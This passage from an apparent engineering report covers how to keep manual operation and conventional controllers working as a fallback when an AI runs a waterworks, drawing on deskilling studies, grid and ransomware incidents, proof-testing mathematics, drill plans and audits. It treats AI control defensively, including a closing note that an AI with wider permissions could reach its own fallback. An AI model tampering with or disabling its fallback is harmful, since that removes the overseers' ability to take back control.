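The specification requires 36. To reach that, the reservoir would need to hold 9.1 hours' supply at the start:

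3.5 + 2 + (36 × 0.1) = 9.1 hours

The waterworks can store about ten hours of water when full, so it could raise the AI's minimum level at night from eight hours to a little over nine, and allow 3.5 hours for a night takeover. It would lose some of the savings from pumping when electricity is cheap. The alternative is a second night operator who can leave for the valves at once, which costs more but also helps with failures that the sensor would miss.

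Better displays can help operators notice and diagnose problems faster. Endsley found that the flight computer at Cali showed its programmed route clearly but gave the crew no view of the terrain, and she recommended a single display with the information pilots need to check the computer against reality. An AI's control screen can have the same fault if it shows the settings the AI has chosen but little about the state of the plant. The night operator needs to see the measured chlorine, the reservoir level, the AI's recent changes and the time left before the affected water reaches the first homes.

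Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a continuous stream of AI alerts can overload operators and delay their response. The NRC fire guide calls for indications diverse enough that operators can recognise a false one. At the waterworks, that means showing both chlorine readings and making any disagreement between them obvious. Under the NRC guidance, owners can count only on alarms and displays that would still work during the failure. If the time-left display runs on the AI's own server, it could go blank when the AI fails.

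## Keeping people able to run the operation without AI

The 210 minutes set aside for a night takeover at the waterworks are enough only if the operators know how to dose chlorine by hand. They may know how this year but not in five years, once practice has stopped and some of them have retired. Inspecting the equipment would not reveal this loss of skill, because every pump and valve could still work perfectly.

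Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why automation tends to weaken operators' ability to take over. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including the rare and difficult cases. The operator gets no practice for those cases, because the automatic system does the ordinary work that used to provide it.

An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only monitored the process for a long time may become a beginner again. Operators take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Someone out of practice can't easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections.

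Knowledge fades too, because people retain it by using it and seeing whether it worked. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of staff who had once run them manually, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills. The waterworks may already have this problem. Its older operators worked for years with the old controllers, but those controllers did the minute-by-minute dosing, so even they may have had little practice dosing by hand. Anyone hired in the past two years has worked only with the AI.

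### Hand skills and thinking skills

Some skills last longer than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, most of it in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off various automatic systems and scored how well the pilots managed.

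The researchers judged the pilots' hand-flying skills rusty but largely intact, even though only two pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that shows them how to steer turned off. The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and only one made no navigation errors.

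The researchers also disabled the alerts that normally report instrument failures, then made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot noticed something odd. But when one altimeter gave a false reading, five pilots did not check it against the others, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off. Pilots who had practised with puzzling readings in their regular training did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

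Casner and colleagues had no comparison group from less automated aircraft, so they could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost to automation. But all 16 said they had once received considerable training in the kind of navigation they now got wrong. If water operators are similar, they will still be able to turn a valve years from now, but they may not know how far to turn it or notice that a chlorine reading is false.

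### Doctors who lost their AI

The best-known field evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths in late 2021. The centres then used it on some dates and not others. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI.

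That is a large fall for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, but other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, and those rates may simply have been returning to normal. Critics add that detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill (objections summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 2026).

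Even when using AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they started using it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skill without AI had already declined. A change in patients or workload would explain the figure just as well.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors used AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The 95% confidence interval for the change in their odds of finding one ran from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, a range that excludes the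 Polish estimate of a 31% fall. The less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but they were also gaining general experience.

The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether and had time to readjust, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. An AI failure at a plant is more like the Polish case, because operators would lose the AI while still used to having it.

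The Polish result also suggests that regular practice may not be enough. The doctors' detection rate fell even though they did almost half their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused. If so, someone also has to measure how well people perform without AI and tell them the results.

Randomised experiments provide clearer evidence of a short-term effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked online volunteers to solve fraction problems, gave some of the volunteers an AI assistant, and then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of two such experiments, with 585 people, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the others solved 77%. Within the AI group, people who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, and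 those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. They chose how to use the AI, so the type of help may not have caused the difference.

In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) likewise found that people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. But both experiments were short and low-stakes, so they are weak evidence about an operator's skills after five years. A closer parallel is a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that when they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

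### Manual operation in real emergencies

On 23 December 2015, attackers got into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. According to E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), they also flooded a call centre with calls, wiped computers, and ruined devices that carried commands to substations, so the companies could not log back in and close the breakers remotely.

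Instead, staff went to the substations, switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. SANS reports that all service was back within three to six hours. The companies had enough people to send, even though one company had lost 30 substations, and the equipment still allowed manual control. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of lecture notes, credits the design of the Ukrainian grid for this and says the computer systems took months to recover fully.

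Closing breakers by hand was also simpler than running a waterworks by hand. Once a crew has closed a breaker, power keeps flowing until something changes, but someone dosing chlorine by hand has to keep adjusting it as the flow and the river water change. Even so, SANS warned that power companies more reliant on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems manually.

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, was short of people with the right skills when ransomware hit it on 19 March 2019. *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019) reports that production lines stopped at some of its 170 plants while others switched to manual operation. According to Security Affairs, the potlines, which process molten aluminium and have to run day and night, were among the operations run manually.

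Some of Hydro's machines were so automated that nobody in the workforce had ever run them by hand. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, Hydro executive Halvor Molland recalls that retired workers came back and offered their expertise. He thinks newspapers exaggerated when they wrote that pensioners had saved the company, but he says Hydro had removed "a few too many buttons" and learned that it made sense to put some manual controls back.

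The factories had also lost their order books. One in Lichtervelde, Belgium, ran almost normally because its sales manager, who distrusted the IT system, printed all the orders every Monday. Elsewhere, staff searched wastepaper baskets for customer details. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* describes a plant where salespeople put on safety gear and carried paper orders to the machines. Most of the group worked without its normal systems for six to eight weeks, and Hydro documented losses of more than 800 million Norwegian kroner.

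Similar recoveries would probably be harder at a plant that an AI had run for a decade. Hydro's retirees could help because they had worked the machines before automation, and there are fewer such people every year. At Yokkaichi, one person can't operate both of the AI's valves at once, so a single returning expert would not be enough. The waterworks still has valves that people can turn by hand, but it needs to make sure enough people know how to use them.

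### A 72-hour test

One proposal, written mainly for chemical plants, would have each plant prove that it could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and with its current staff.

The plant would first list the conditions under which staff must switch the AI off or limit it to giving advice. These might include faulty input data, settings that swing back and forth, or a pressure close to the limit at which the plant trips. Staff could also act on suspicion, for example if the AI's advice conflicted with what operators could see for themselves.

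The proposal would also let the operator at the controls declare an AI emergency without asking anyone. The shift supervisor would decide how long to keep the AI off and whether to shut the plant down. Security staff would investigate but could not veto an urgent safety decision. With a rule like this, the Yokkaichi operators would not have needed to make telephone calls about whether they could stop the AI.

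Each plant would set a target time for reaching stable manual control, such as 30 minutes, and measure it in AI-off drills. That target may be too short, since Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over just to get a feel for what the process was doing. The plant would also track errors made without AI and the share of staff who had taken part in drills. After an emergency, the AI would at first only give advice, while people ran the plant and compared that advice with their own choices.

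The proposal describes a hypothetical exercise at a distillation column that has used AI for three years. The participants expect to stabilise the column within 15 to 30 minutes but find it could take considerably longer, and a junior operator realises they have never run it with the AI off. The example is a reason to run real drills, but it isn't evidence of how they would turn out.

The 72-hour figure is somewhat arbitrary, since Hydro had to manage for weeks and the Ukrainian companies restored power within hours. "Without AI" is also too vague. The waterworks could pass by letting the old controllers run everything for three days, without showing whether its operators could dose chlorine by hand. The waterworks' own specification is more useful because it separately requires 30 days on the old controllers and 36 hours by hand.

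### What practice costs

Practising without AI often gives up only a small part of its benefits. At Yokkaichi, where the AI cuts steam use by 40%, running the column by hand for one week a year would raise annual steam use by about 1.3%.

The risk of harm during a drill is more serious. An out-of-practice operator could add too much of a treatment chemical to the water or burst a main. In a hospital, a patient could get a worse examination because the clinician is working without AI. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* still proposes that clinicians periodically handle cases without AI, to measure what they can do unaided.

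Operators can use simulators to practise handling the most dangerous faults. Bainbridge thought a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so she argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

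Finding enough people may be harder. Suppose running the waterworks by hand takes three people at a time: one in the control room, one at the pumps and valves, and one dosing and testing chlorine. Two crews working alternate 12-hour shifts would need six people. In normal operation, with two operators by day and one at night, the waterworks can manage with about seven on its staff. If each has an 80% chance of being available in an emergency, the chance of getting at least six is

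7 × 0.8⁶ × 0.2 + 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.58

Training three maintenance technicians to help would raise the chance to about 97%. The true figure would be lower, because a snowstorm or a flu outbreak could keep many workers away at once. If managers cut the staff to five because the AI was working well, and no one else was trained, the waterworks could not keep up these shifts, however skilled the operators were.

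No number of trained people could balance a power grid within milliseconds or inspect every connection on a large computer network. Bainbridge thought very fast failures required a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

People don't always have to match the AI's performance. The AI at the waterworks adjusts the pumps every minute to save electricity. Operators could leave the pumps at a steady speed for hours and waste some power, as long as they produced 70% of normal output and the water was safe.

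### A drill plan for the waterworks

The waterworks can start by writing down when the operator on duty must switch off the AI, such as when a hand-tested sample contradicts the AI's chlorine reading, pump speeds swing for no clear reason, or the reservoir falls below its minimum. The operator may also switch it off on suspicion and never needs permission to do so. The control room keeps dosing tables, valve maps and telephone numbers on paper.

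The staff then practise on a fixed schedule:

| Exercise | How often | What happens | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis on paper or a simple simulator | Weekly | Operators explain unfamiliar readings and calculate a chlorine dose before seeing the AI's answer | Right cause and a safe dose within 30 minutes |
| AI off, old controllers on | Twice a month, for four hours | One operator leads while an instructor adds simulated faults on a practice screen | Stable operation within 30 minutes |
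| Manual operation by day | Every three months, for six hours | Three people run the pumps and dosing by hand | Ready within two hours, then 70% of normal output with safe chlorine levels |
| Night call-out | Twice a year, unannounced, for four hours | With the old controllers running the plant, the night operator calls a colleague, who drives in and goes to the valves | In position within 180 minutes |
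| 72 hours without AI | Once a year | The old controllers run the plant, except during one of the manual sessions | Normal supply to the town throughout |

Operators practise diagnosis most often because thinking skills seem to fade fastest. Casner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which pilots' thinking skills had declined significantly after four months without flying. If seven operators take turns leading the twice-monthly drills, each leads one about every three and a half months. The instructor should keep changing the faults so that operators don't just memorise a few.

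Operators give their own answer before seeing the AI's because the volunteers who took answers straight from the AI did worst when they had to work without it. Answering first may only preserve skill, since *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that restricting the AI's answers can prevent losses but has not yet made people better than those who practised without AI.

The four manual sessions have 12 places in total each year, so each of the ten trained people can take part at least once. That may be enough to maintain manual skills that people have already learned well. New staff should run the plant by hand under supervision before they take charge of a shift with the AI.

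The reservoir limits how long they can practise. If the crew produces 70% of normal output while the town uses the normal amount, a six-hour session draws down

6 × 0.3 = 1.8 hours' supply

A six-hour session lowers the reservoir from ten hours' supply to 8.2, just above the daytime minimum of eight. The AI or the old controllers can then refill it before night. A full 36-hour session would use 10.8 hours' supply, more than the reservoir holds, so the waterworks can't rehearse the full period of manual operation unless the crew can meet more than 70% of demand or the town agrees to use less water. Six-hour sessions also won't show how well people work when they are tired.

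The automatic monitor and the second chlorine sensor stay on throughout every drill. The crew goes back to the old controllers if the reservoir falls to eight hours' supply, a chlorine test is outside the limits, or a real fault occurs. Managers record the result without punishing anyone, since operators who fear blame may keep a failing drill going too long.

The whole plan keeps the AI off for about 194 hours a year, or 2% of the time. If the AI's savings are spread evenly over the year, the town gives up about 2% of them. Overtime for the extra people would probably cost more than those lost savings.

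## Testing and auditing that the fallback still works

Equipment that normally stands idle can break without anyone noticing, which engineers call a hidden failure. If the AI's server at the waterworks breaks down, the pumps stop receiving commands and an alarm sounds. But if a circuit board burns out in one of the old controllers while the AI is running the plant, no one finds out until someone tests the controllers or the town needs them.

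*Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains that the longer equipment goes without a test, the more likely it is that an undetected fault has disabled it. Proof tests are periodic tests meant to reveal such faults so they can be repaired.

### The chance that an idle fallback is broken

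Suppose hidden faults disable the old controllers at a rate of λ per year. Staff test the controllers every T years and immediately repair whatever they find. The controllers work just after a test. After t years, the chance that they have broken is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The AI could fail at any point between two tests, so what matters is the average over the whole interval. Since λt rises in a straight line from zero to λT, its average is half the final value:

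average chance of failure when needed ≈ λT ÷ 2

With 0.02 hidden failures a year, or one every 50 years, and yearly tests, this gives

0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01

That is the 1% used earlier to calculate how often the AI and the old controllers would fail together, and it holds only if the test finds every fault. Bell and Main (2012), in *Proof Testing … the Challenges*, distinguish such perfect tests from imperfect ones, and nearly all real tests are imperfect. As HSE points out, technicians can't test some parts, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions, without destroying them. They can't test others while the plant is running, or without exposing themselves to high pressure or toxic material. Sometimes the test method misses faults. exida, a safety consultancy, says engineers who understand this never use equations that assume a perfect test.

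At the waterworks, a yearly test on a mild day with the mains power on would not reveal a dead backup battery, or a programming error that matters only at very high flow. Suppose the test finds 70% of faults and the other 30% wait for an overhaul every ten years:

0.7 × 0.02 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 0.02 × 10/2 = 0.037

The chance that the fallback fails is now 3.7%. If the AI fails twice a year for unrelated reasons, the average time between AI failures with no working fallback drops from 50 years to about 13. The table compares some ways to lengthen that time.

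| Testing arrangement | Average chance that the controllers fail when needed |
|---|---|
| Yearly test finding 70% of faults, overhaul every ten years | 3.7% |
| Same test every month | 3.1% |
| Yearly test, overhaul every five years | 2.2% |
| Yearly test finding 90% of faults, overhaul every ten years | 1.9% |

Running the same test twelve times as often achieves little, because it misses the same faults every time. Cutting mains power for an hour during the yearly test, so that the battery has to carry the load, would probably reveal more.

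The risk is higher than this average just before the overhaul, when the faults that the yearly test can't find have accumulated for ten years. Those faults alone give a 6% chance that the controllers won't work. The rate of 0.02 is also uncertain, because it would normally come from manufacturers or from records of similar equipment elsewhere. A constant rate is a poor assumption for electronics old enough to be wearing out.

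### How little a run of successes proves

Instead of estimating failure rates, managers could switch to the fallback many times and count the successes, but this is slow. As calculated earlier, showing 99% reliability with 95% confidence takes 299 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the total needed rises to 473. The drill plan switches the plant to the old controllers twice a month, so 299 tests would take more than twelve years.

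After n successes and no failures, the lowest reliability consistent with the results at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/n):

| Successful tests in a row | Reliability shown with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 24 (a year of twice-monthly drills) | 88% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The true reliability may be much higher than these figures. A few tests are also far better at exposing a bad fallback than at proving that one is reliable. For example, a fallback that fails 30% of the time has less than a 3% chance of passing ten tests in a row.

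Utilities with the same equipment could pool their test results. Thirteen waterworks with identical controllers and the same drill plan would together complete 312 tests in a year, but the pooled results would be weak evidence about a plant that maintained its controllers worse than the others did.

Staff can also learn more from each test by recording measurements as well as whether the equipment passed. For example, the inlet valve on the small tank has to close within four minutes. If it takes 3:10 one year, 3:25 the next and 3:40 the year after, it has passed all three tests, but at that rate it will be too slow within two years.

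### Industries that already test their fallbacks

Chemical plants follow IEC 61511, an international standard for automatic safety systems. The owner has to estimate each safety function's average chance of failing when needed, and test the function as often as the estimate assumes. The standard sorts functions into levels by this chance of failure. Level 1, the lowest, covers chances between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and level 2 covers those between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. By this measure, the old controllers are on the border between the two levels with a perfect yearly test, and well inside level 1 with the imperfect one.

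Nuclear plants need electricity to cool the reactor even after it shuts down, so they keep diesel generators in case the grid fails. American plants typically start each diesel about once a month and run it under load for at least an hour. Every 18 to 24 months, they also simulate a loss of outside power and run each diesel for 24 hours. If one diesel breaks, the owner must usually repair it within 72 hours or shut down the reactor, although some plants are allowed longer.

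The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the grid in the United States and much of Canada. Its standard EOP-005 covers restoring power after a blackout. Restoration begins with black-start units, which are generators that can start without electricity from the grid. Grid operators must have each unit tested at least every three years, including its ability to start in isolation. They must also verify the whole restoration plan at least every five years, but simulation or analysis of real events is enough.

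Another NERC standard, EOP-008, deals with the loss of a control centre and comes closest to what the waterworks needs. The backup must take over within two hours, and the main and backup arrangements must not depend on each other. Once a year, staff must switch to the backup, time the switchover and operate from the backup for at least two hours. This tests both the switchover and the backup equipment.

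### The Iberian restart

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a report by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, ranks it as the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years. The blackout put idle equipment to use that afternoon, both the diesel generators at nuclear plants and the units that restart the grid.

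The emergency diesels did well when all seven Spanish reactors lost outside power and the four that were running shut down automatically. According to the *Summary Report on the Events and Actions of the NPPs* (2026) from CSN, Spain's nuclear regulator, the diesels started and picked up their loads, except for one of four at Trillo, which failed to start. A further diesel then started in its place. Trillo was refuelling at the time and needed only two diesels. A single failure among so many diesels is consistent with a good testing programme, and the design allowed for it.

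Restarting the grid itself was harder. Spain's plans relied on hydroelectric plants in each of seven zones that could start without power from the grid (a black start), according to the Spanish government's report on the blackout. Each would supply a small isolated network, and operators would then join these networks. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the findings of a European expert panel, reports that attempts failed in Galicia, East Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia. Those areas had to wait for power from their neighbours. Some black-start units did not start at all, as heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* also notes. In Portugal, the first two started only at 16:11 and 17:26 Spanish time, according to the chronology in *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, an online encyclopaedia entry.

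Spain received power from France within eleven minutes and from Morocco within about half an hour, although the Moroccan link later tripped and operators had to restart the southern island. According to Power Peak Digest, eight black-start islands were running in Spain by 15:30. The whole Spanish transmission network was back by about 04:00 the next morning. The recovery was respectable, but a country without connected neighbours would have had to rely on the units that struggled.

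Three Spanish nuclear plants regained outside power and then lost it again. The plant-by-plant tables in CSN's *Informe resumen sobre los eventos y las actuaciones de las CCNN* (2026), the Spanish original of the regulator's report, show that Trillo regained a supply at 14:03, lost it four times and had it back for good only at 20:28. The Spanish government's chronology, however, has every nuclear plant confirming by 14:46 that its outside supply was secure. CSN explains that operators often had to repeat steps because their procedures assumed a local outage with a working grid nearby.

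A test of one hydro unit on an ordinary day could not have revealed this. It also could not have shown that solar panels nobody could control would destabilise some of the islands, another problem Power Magazine reports. The panel recommended mandatory, realistic tests of black starts and island operation every three years, and joint training for the companies that would have to restore the grid together, but its recommendations are voluntary. Digital Substation adds that units would need a test after significant changes to their voltage regulators or protection systems.

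The waterworks' night plan has a similar weakness because it depends on phoning a colleague at home. During the blackout, three of the five Spanish nuclear sites had trouble locating their relief staff, and communications were patchy at all five.

### Amazon's case against fallbacks

Some engineers go further and conclude from failures like these that fallbacks are usually a mistake. In *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, Gabrielson (2019) explains why Amazon almost never uses them in its computer services. He uses "fallback" to mean a different way of getting the same result, as opposed to a second copy of the usual way.

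He argues that fallbacks are hard to test. An engineer can simulate the failure of one component, but in practice that component usually fails because of a larger problem, and the fallback has to start while that problem is still going on. It may be running for the first time in years, and the people who wrote it have probably forgotten how it works.

*Modes Considered Harmful* (2006), the internal memo on which Gabrielson based the article, illustrates this with an insurance company worker who has half an hour to run a vital program or be fired. The worker would feel confident if the program last ran three minutes ago, but would expect to lose the job if it last ran ten years ago. A program can stop working even if nobody touches it, because a disk fills up, a settings file disappears, or a change elsewhere breaks something it needs.

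A fallback can also make things worse. In about 2001, Amazon's website began showing delivery times for every product. The figures came from a database that could not handle the site's traffic, so each web server kept recent answers in a local store called a cache. If the cache failed, the server would query the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, and every server queried the database, which locked up and brought down the whole website. Amazon's warehouses worldwide also stopped, because they used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have lost the delivery times. Testing the loss of a single cache would not have exposed the danger, because the database could handle one server's queries.

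Gabrielson also finds a flaw in the reasoning behind many fallbacks. The team had built the caches because the database could not cope with direct queries, so it made no sense to rely on direct queries in an emergency. If a fallback is good enough to use when other things are already going wrong, there is little reason not to use it all the time. Otherwise, he writes, "switching to this mode only increases the chaos".

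Amazon prefers to spend money on making the main system more reliable rather than on a fallback. It keeps identical copies so that another can take over, and sends data to services in advance so that they can keep working when a service they depend on fails. Where two different methods must exist, Amazon runs both continuously and uses answers from both, so that a fault in either shows up at once.

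The argument applies to the waterworks. The AI might fail during a flood, when the river is muddy, the power is flickering and several alarms are sounding. The plant would then switch to controllers that have never run it in those conditions. A utility with ten pumping stations could also repeat the database failure. If all ten restarted their pumps at full speed together, they might burst a main, even though each station had passed its own test.

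### Using the fallback in normal operation

Amazon's recommendation to use identical copies applies less well to AI than the rest of its advice. Amazon's engineers can usually find and fix faults in their own program, but a second copy of the waterworks' AI would repeat the first one's mistakes.

Running both methods all the time is much better advice. The old controllers could receive live readings and calculate settings every minute, with their outputs disconnected from the pumps. An alarm would sound if one stopped calculating or calculated a dangerous dose, so operators would learn of a burnt-out board within minutes. This arrangement, often called shadow mode, does not test the switch or the wiring from the controllers to the pumps, so testing also requires letting the old controllers run the plant.

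Gabrielson himself says that if a fallback is essential, engineers should use it in normal operation as often as possible. The drill plan already does this twice a month. Faults that ordinary running can reveal would then lie hidden for about a week on average. Their contribution to the chance of failure falls from 0.7% to about 0.03%:

0.7 × 0.02 × (1/24) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0003

The remaining 30% of faults still contribute 3%. To find them, staff need to run the controllers during high demand, with muddy water and on backup power. They should add these conditions gradually, starting when the reservoir is full.

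His question about why anyone would accept an inferior method is easier to answer for the old controllers than for manual operation. The old controllers waste electricity, and the town can tolerate a higher bill for a month. Manual operation supplies 70% of normal output, which would be enough on most days but perhaps not during a heatwave or a large fire. Anyone choosing a fallback should be able to name what it gives up and explain why people could do without it on a bad day.

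Some fallbacks can't be part of normal operation. Nobody can black out a country to practise restarting it, or take a patient off a vital drug to see whether the nurses respond in time. An explosion suppressor works only once. If an AI runs a grid closer to its limits than conventional controls can manage, the operators would have to reduce the load before the AI could practise handing over to those controls.

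In such cases, engineers can test the parts separately, use simulators, set off a few suppressors from each batch, or wait for a planned shutdown. Separate tests need to overlap, because if one team checks everything from the sensor to the controller's output terminal and another checks everything from the pump's input terminal onwards, both could miss a broken cable between the terminals. Real failures are worth recording as carefully as tests, since they include conditions that nobody would create on purpose.

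### When a test causes the harm

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of a fallback. Engineers wanted to know whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the emergency diesel generators took over. For the test, the operators ran the reactor in an unstable condition with some safety systems disabled.

A test can also disable the equipment it is meant to check. During the first eight minutes of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, two closed valves blocked the emergency supply of water to the steam generators. Staff had closed them for a test two days earlier and may have forgotten to reopen them. If one test in 200 leaves the old controllers disconnected until the next test, the chance that they fail when needed rises by 0.5 percentage points, however often staff test. A second person should therefore check every switch and valve after each test.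 Tests also cause wear. In 1984 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved to reduce the number of rapid cold starts in diesel testing because they were damaging the engines.

The best interval between tests depends on how dangerous they are. Suppose the AI fails D times a year, each test has a chance h of causing harm, and that harm is as bad as an unprotected AI failure. If the test is otherwise perfect,

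harmful events per year = D × λT/2 + h/T

The first term grows as tests become rarer and the second grows as they become more frequent. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at T = √(2h/Dλ). With two AI failures and 0.02 hidden failures a year, the results are:

| Time between tests | Years between harmful events if 1 test in 1,000 causes harm | Years between harmful events if 1 test in 10,000 causes harm |
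|---|---|---|
| One week | 19 | 179 |
| Half a month | 40 | 309 |
| One month | 73 | 349 |
| Three months | 111 | 185 |
| One year | 48 | 50 |

If one test in 1,000 causes harm, testing every week is worse than testing once a year, and the best interval is a little under three months. If one in 10,000 does, the best interval is about 26 days. The waterworks' twice-monthly switchovers are therefore sensible only if each one is very safe. Staff can make them safer by filling the reservoir first, changing pump speeds slowly and leaving the automatic monitor on, and should do so before testing more often.

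### An audit for the waterworks

The staff run the tests, and outsiders audit them once a year. The audit team might consist of an operator from another waterworks, a control engineer with no stake in the AI contract, and an inspector from the water regulator. SUBSAFE audits also rely mainly on peers. The AI's vendor and the technicians who maintain the old controllers answer questions but do not judge the results.

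Suppose the certification boundary contains 40 items. The team examines the four most important every year: the switch that disconnects the AI, the old controllers, the chlorine sensors and the backup power supply. It also draws ten of the other 36 at random. If four of those 36 have false or missing records, the sample has about a 75% chance of including at least one of them. If only one does, the chance is 28%. Sampling works well for catching general carelessness but poorly for catching a single fault, so staff still have to test every item themselves.

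The audit coincides with the yearly 72 hours without AI so that the auditors can watch the switchover. They choose how the AI fails and tell only the shift supervisor in advance. They might cut power to its server, freeze its commands or block its network connection.

| What the auditors want to know | What they check | What counts as evidence | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether control switches in time | One live switchover | A timed log from a recorder that the AI can't alter | The vendor's reliability figure |
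| Whether the controllers keep working | The 72-hour run, with at least an hour on backup power | Flow, pressure and chlorine readings throughout | A successful start |
| Whether the chlorine readings are right | Both sensors | The auditors' own water samples, tested at another laboratory | Agreement between the sensors |
| Whether valves move as they should | The tank's inlet valve and any others in the sample | Closing times, measured before anyone cleans or greases the valve | A ticked box |
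| Whether staff can summon help at night | One call-out without mobile phones | The time at which the colleague reaches the valves | A list of telephone numbers |

The rule about cleaning and greasing matters because a technician who frees a stiff valve before testing it will record a pass, even if the valve would have stuck had the town needed it that morning.

HSE's *Discipline guidance* tells assessors to expect details of how often a chemical site tests its safety systems and how it arrived at that frequency. The waterworks should likewise keep its calculation on file, and the auditors should compare it with the test results. At an estimated 0.02 hidden failures a year, the chance of finding two or more in five years is about 1 in 200. If staff have found two, the estimate is almost certainly wrong. The true rate may be closer to 0.4 a year. With yearly tests, there would then be roughly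 a one-in-five chance that the controllers are broken when the town needs them.

The consequences of a failed audit need to be written down in advance. If a test of the old controllers is overdue or its record is missing, the AI gives up control and the old controllers run the plant until staff complete the test. The AI also gives up control if the automatic monitor is faulty, since the old controllers can run without the monitor.

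A different rule has to apply if the old controllers themselves failed. Turning off the AI would leave the town depending on manual operation, which is probably riskier than leaving the AI on and watching it closely. The waterworks could borrow the nuclear industry's time limit and let the AI continue for up to 72 hours. During that time, the waterworks would keep two operators on site day and night and at least 9.1 hours' supply in the reservoir. If technicians had not repaired the controllers by then, the AI could only recommend settings, and an operator would have to approve each one.

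After any repair, staff also need to work out how long the fault had been there. A fault found in a yearly test has existed for six months on average, and during that time the AI was running without the fallback staff believed it had. The waterworks should report this as a near miss, even if the AI worked perfectly, and check every other part of the same make and age.

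## Recertifying after changes and deciding who may refuse

Suppose auditors finish inspecting the waterworks in June, satisfied that it can run without its AI. In July the vendor installs a new model, in August the plant adds a filter, and in September two operators leave. Much of the evidence from June concerns equipment, software or staff that have since changed, so somebody has to decide which parts of it are still valid.

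On a submarine, work on a certified part suspends its certification until the yard has retested the part and someone has signed the records. A waterworks that uses AI needs a similar procedure, but many of the relevant changes happen without any work on the fallback itself.

### Changes that void the evidence

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws on Leveson's work to list four things any controller, human or machine, needs: goals and safety limits, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. Leveson argues that accidents often happen because the controller's model no longer matches the process. After any change, staff can therefore check whether the old controllers and the operators still have all four.

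| Change | What it could break | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The AI may run the plant in conditions from which nobody has tested a switchover | The AI's own tests, and a switchover from the edge of its limits if earlier ones began well inside them |
| Retraining | The same, and the AI may have learned from a month when a sensor was wrong | The same, plus a check of the new data |
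| Silent update by the supplier | Staff no longer know which version they tested | Everything that depends on the version, until the supplier explains what changed |
| Wider permissions | The AI may now be able to reach the fallback | The search for shared causes, and tests of what the AI's accounts can do |
| New plant equipment | The fallback may no longer recover from the same conditions | The monitor's limits, the old controllers' settings and the manual dosing tables |
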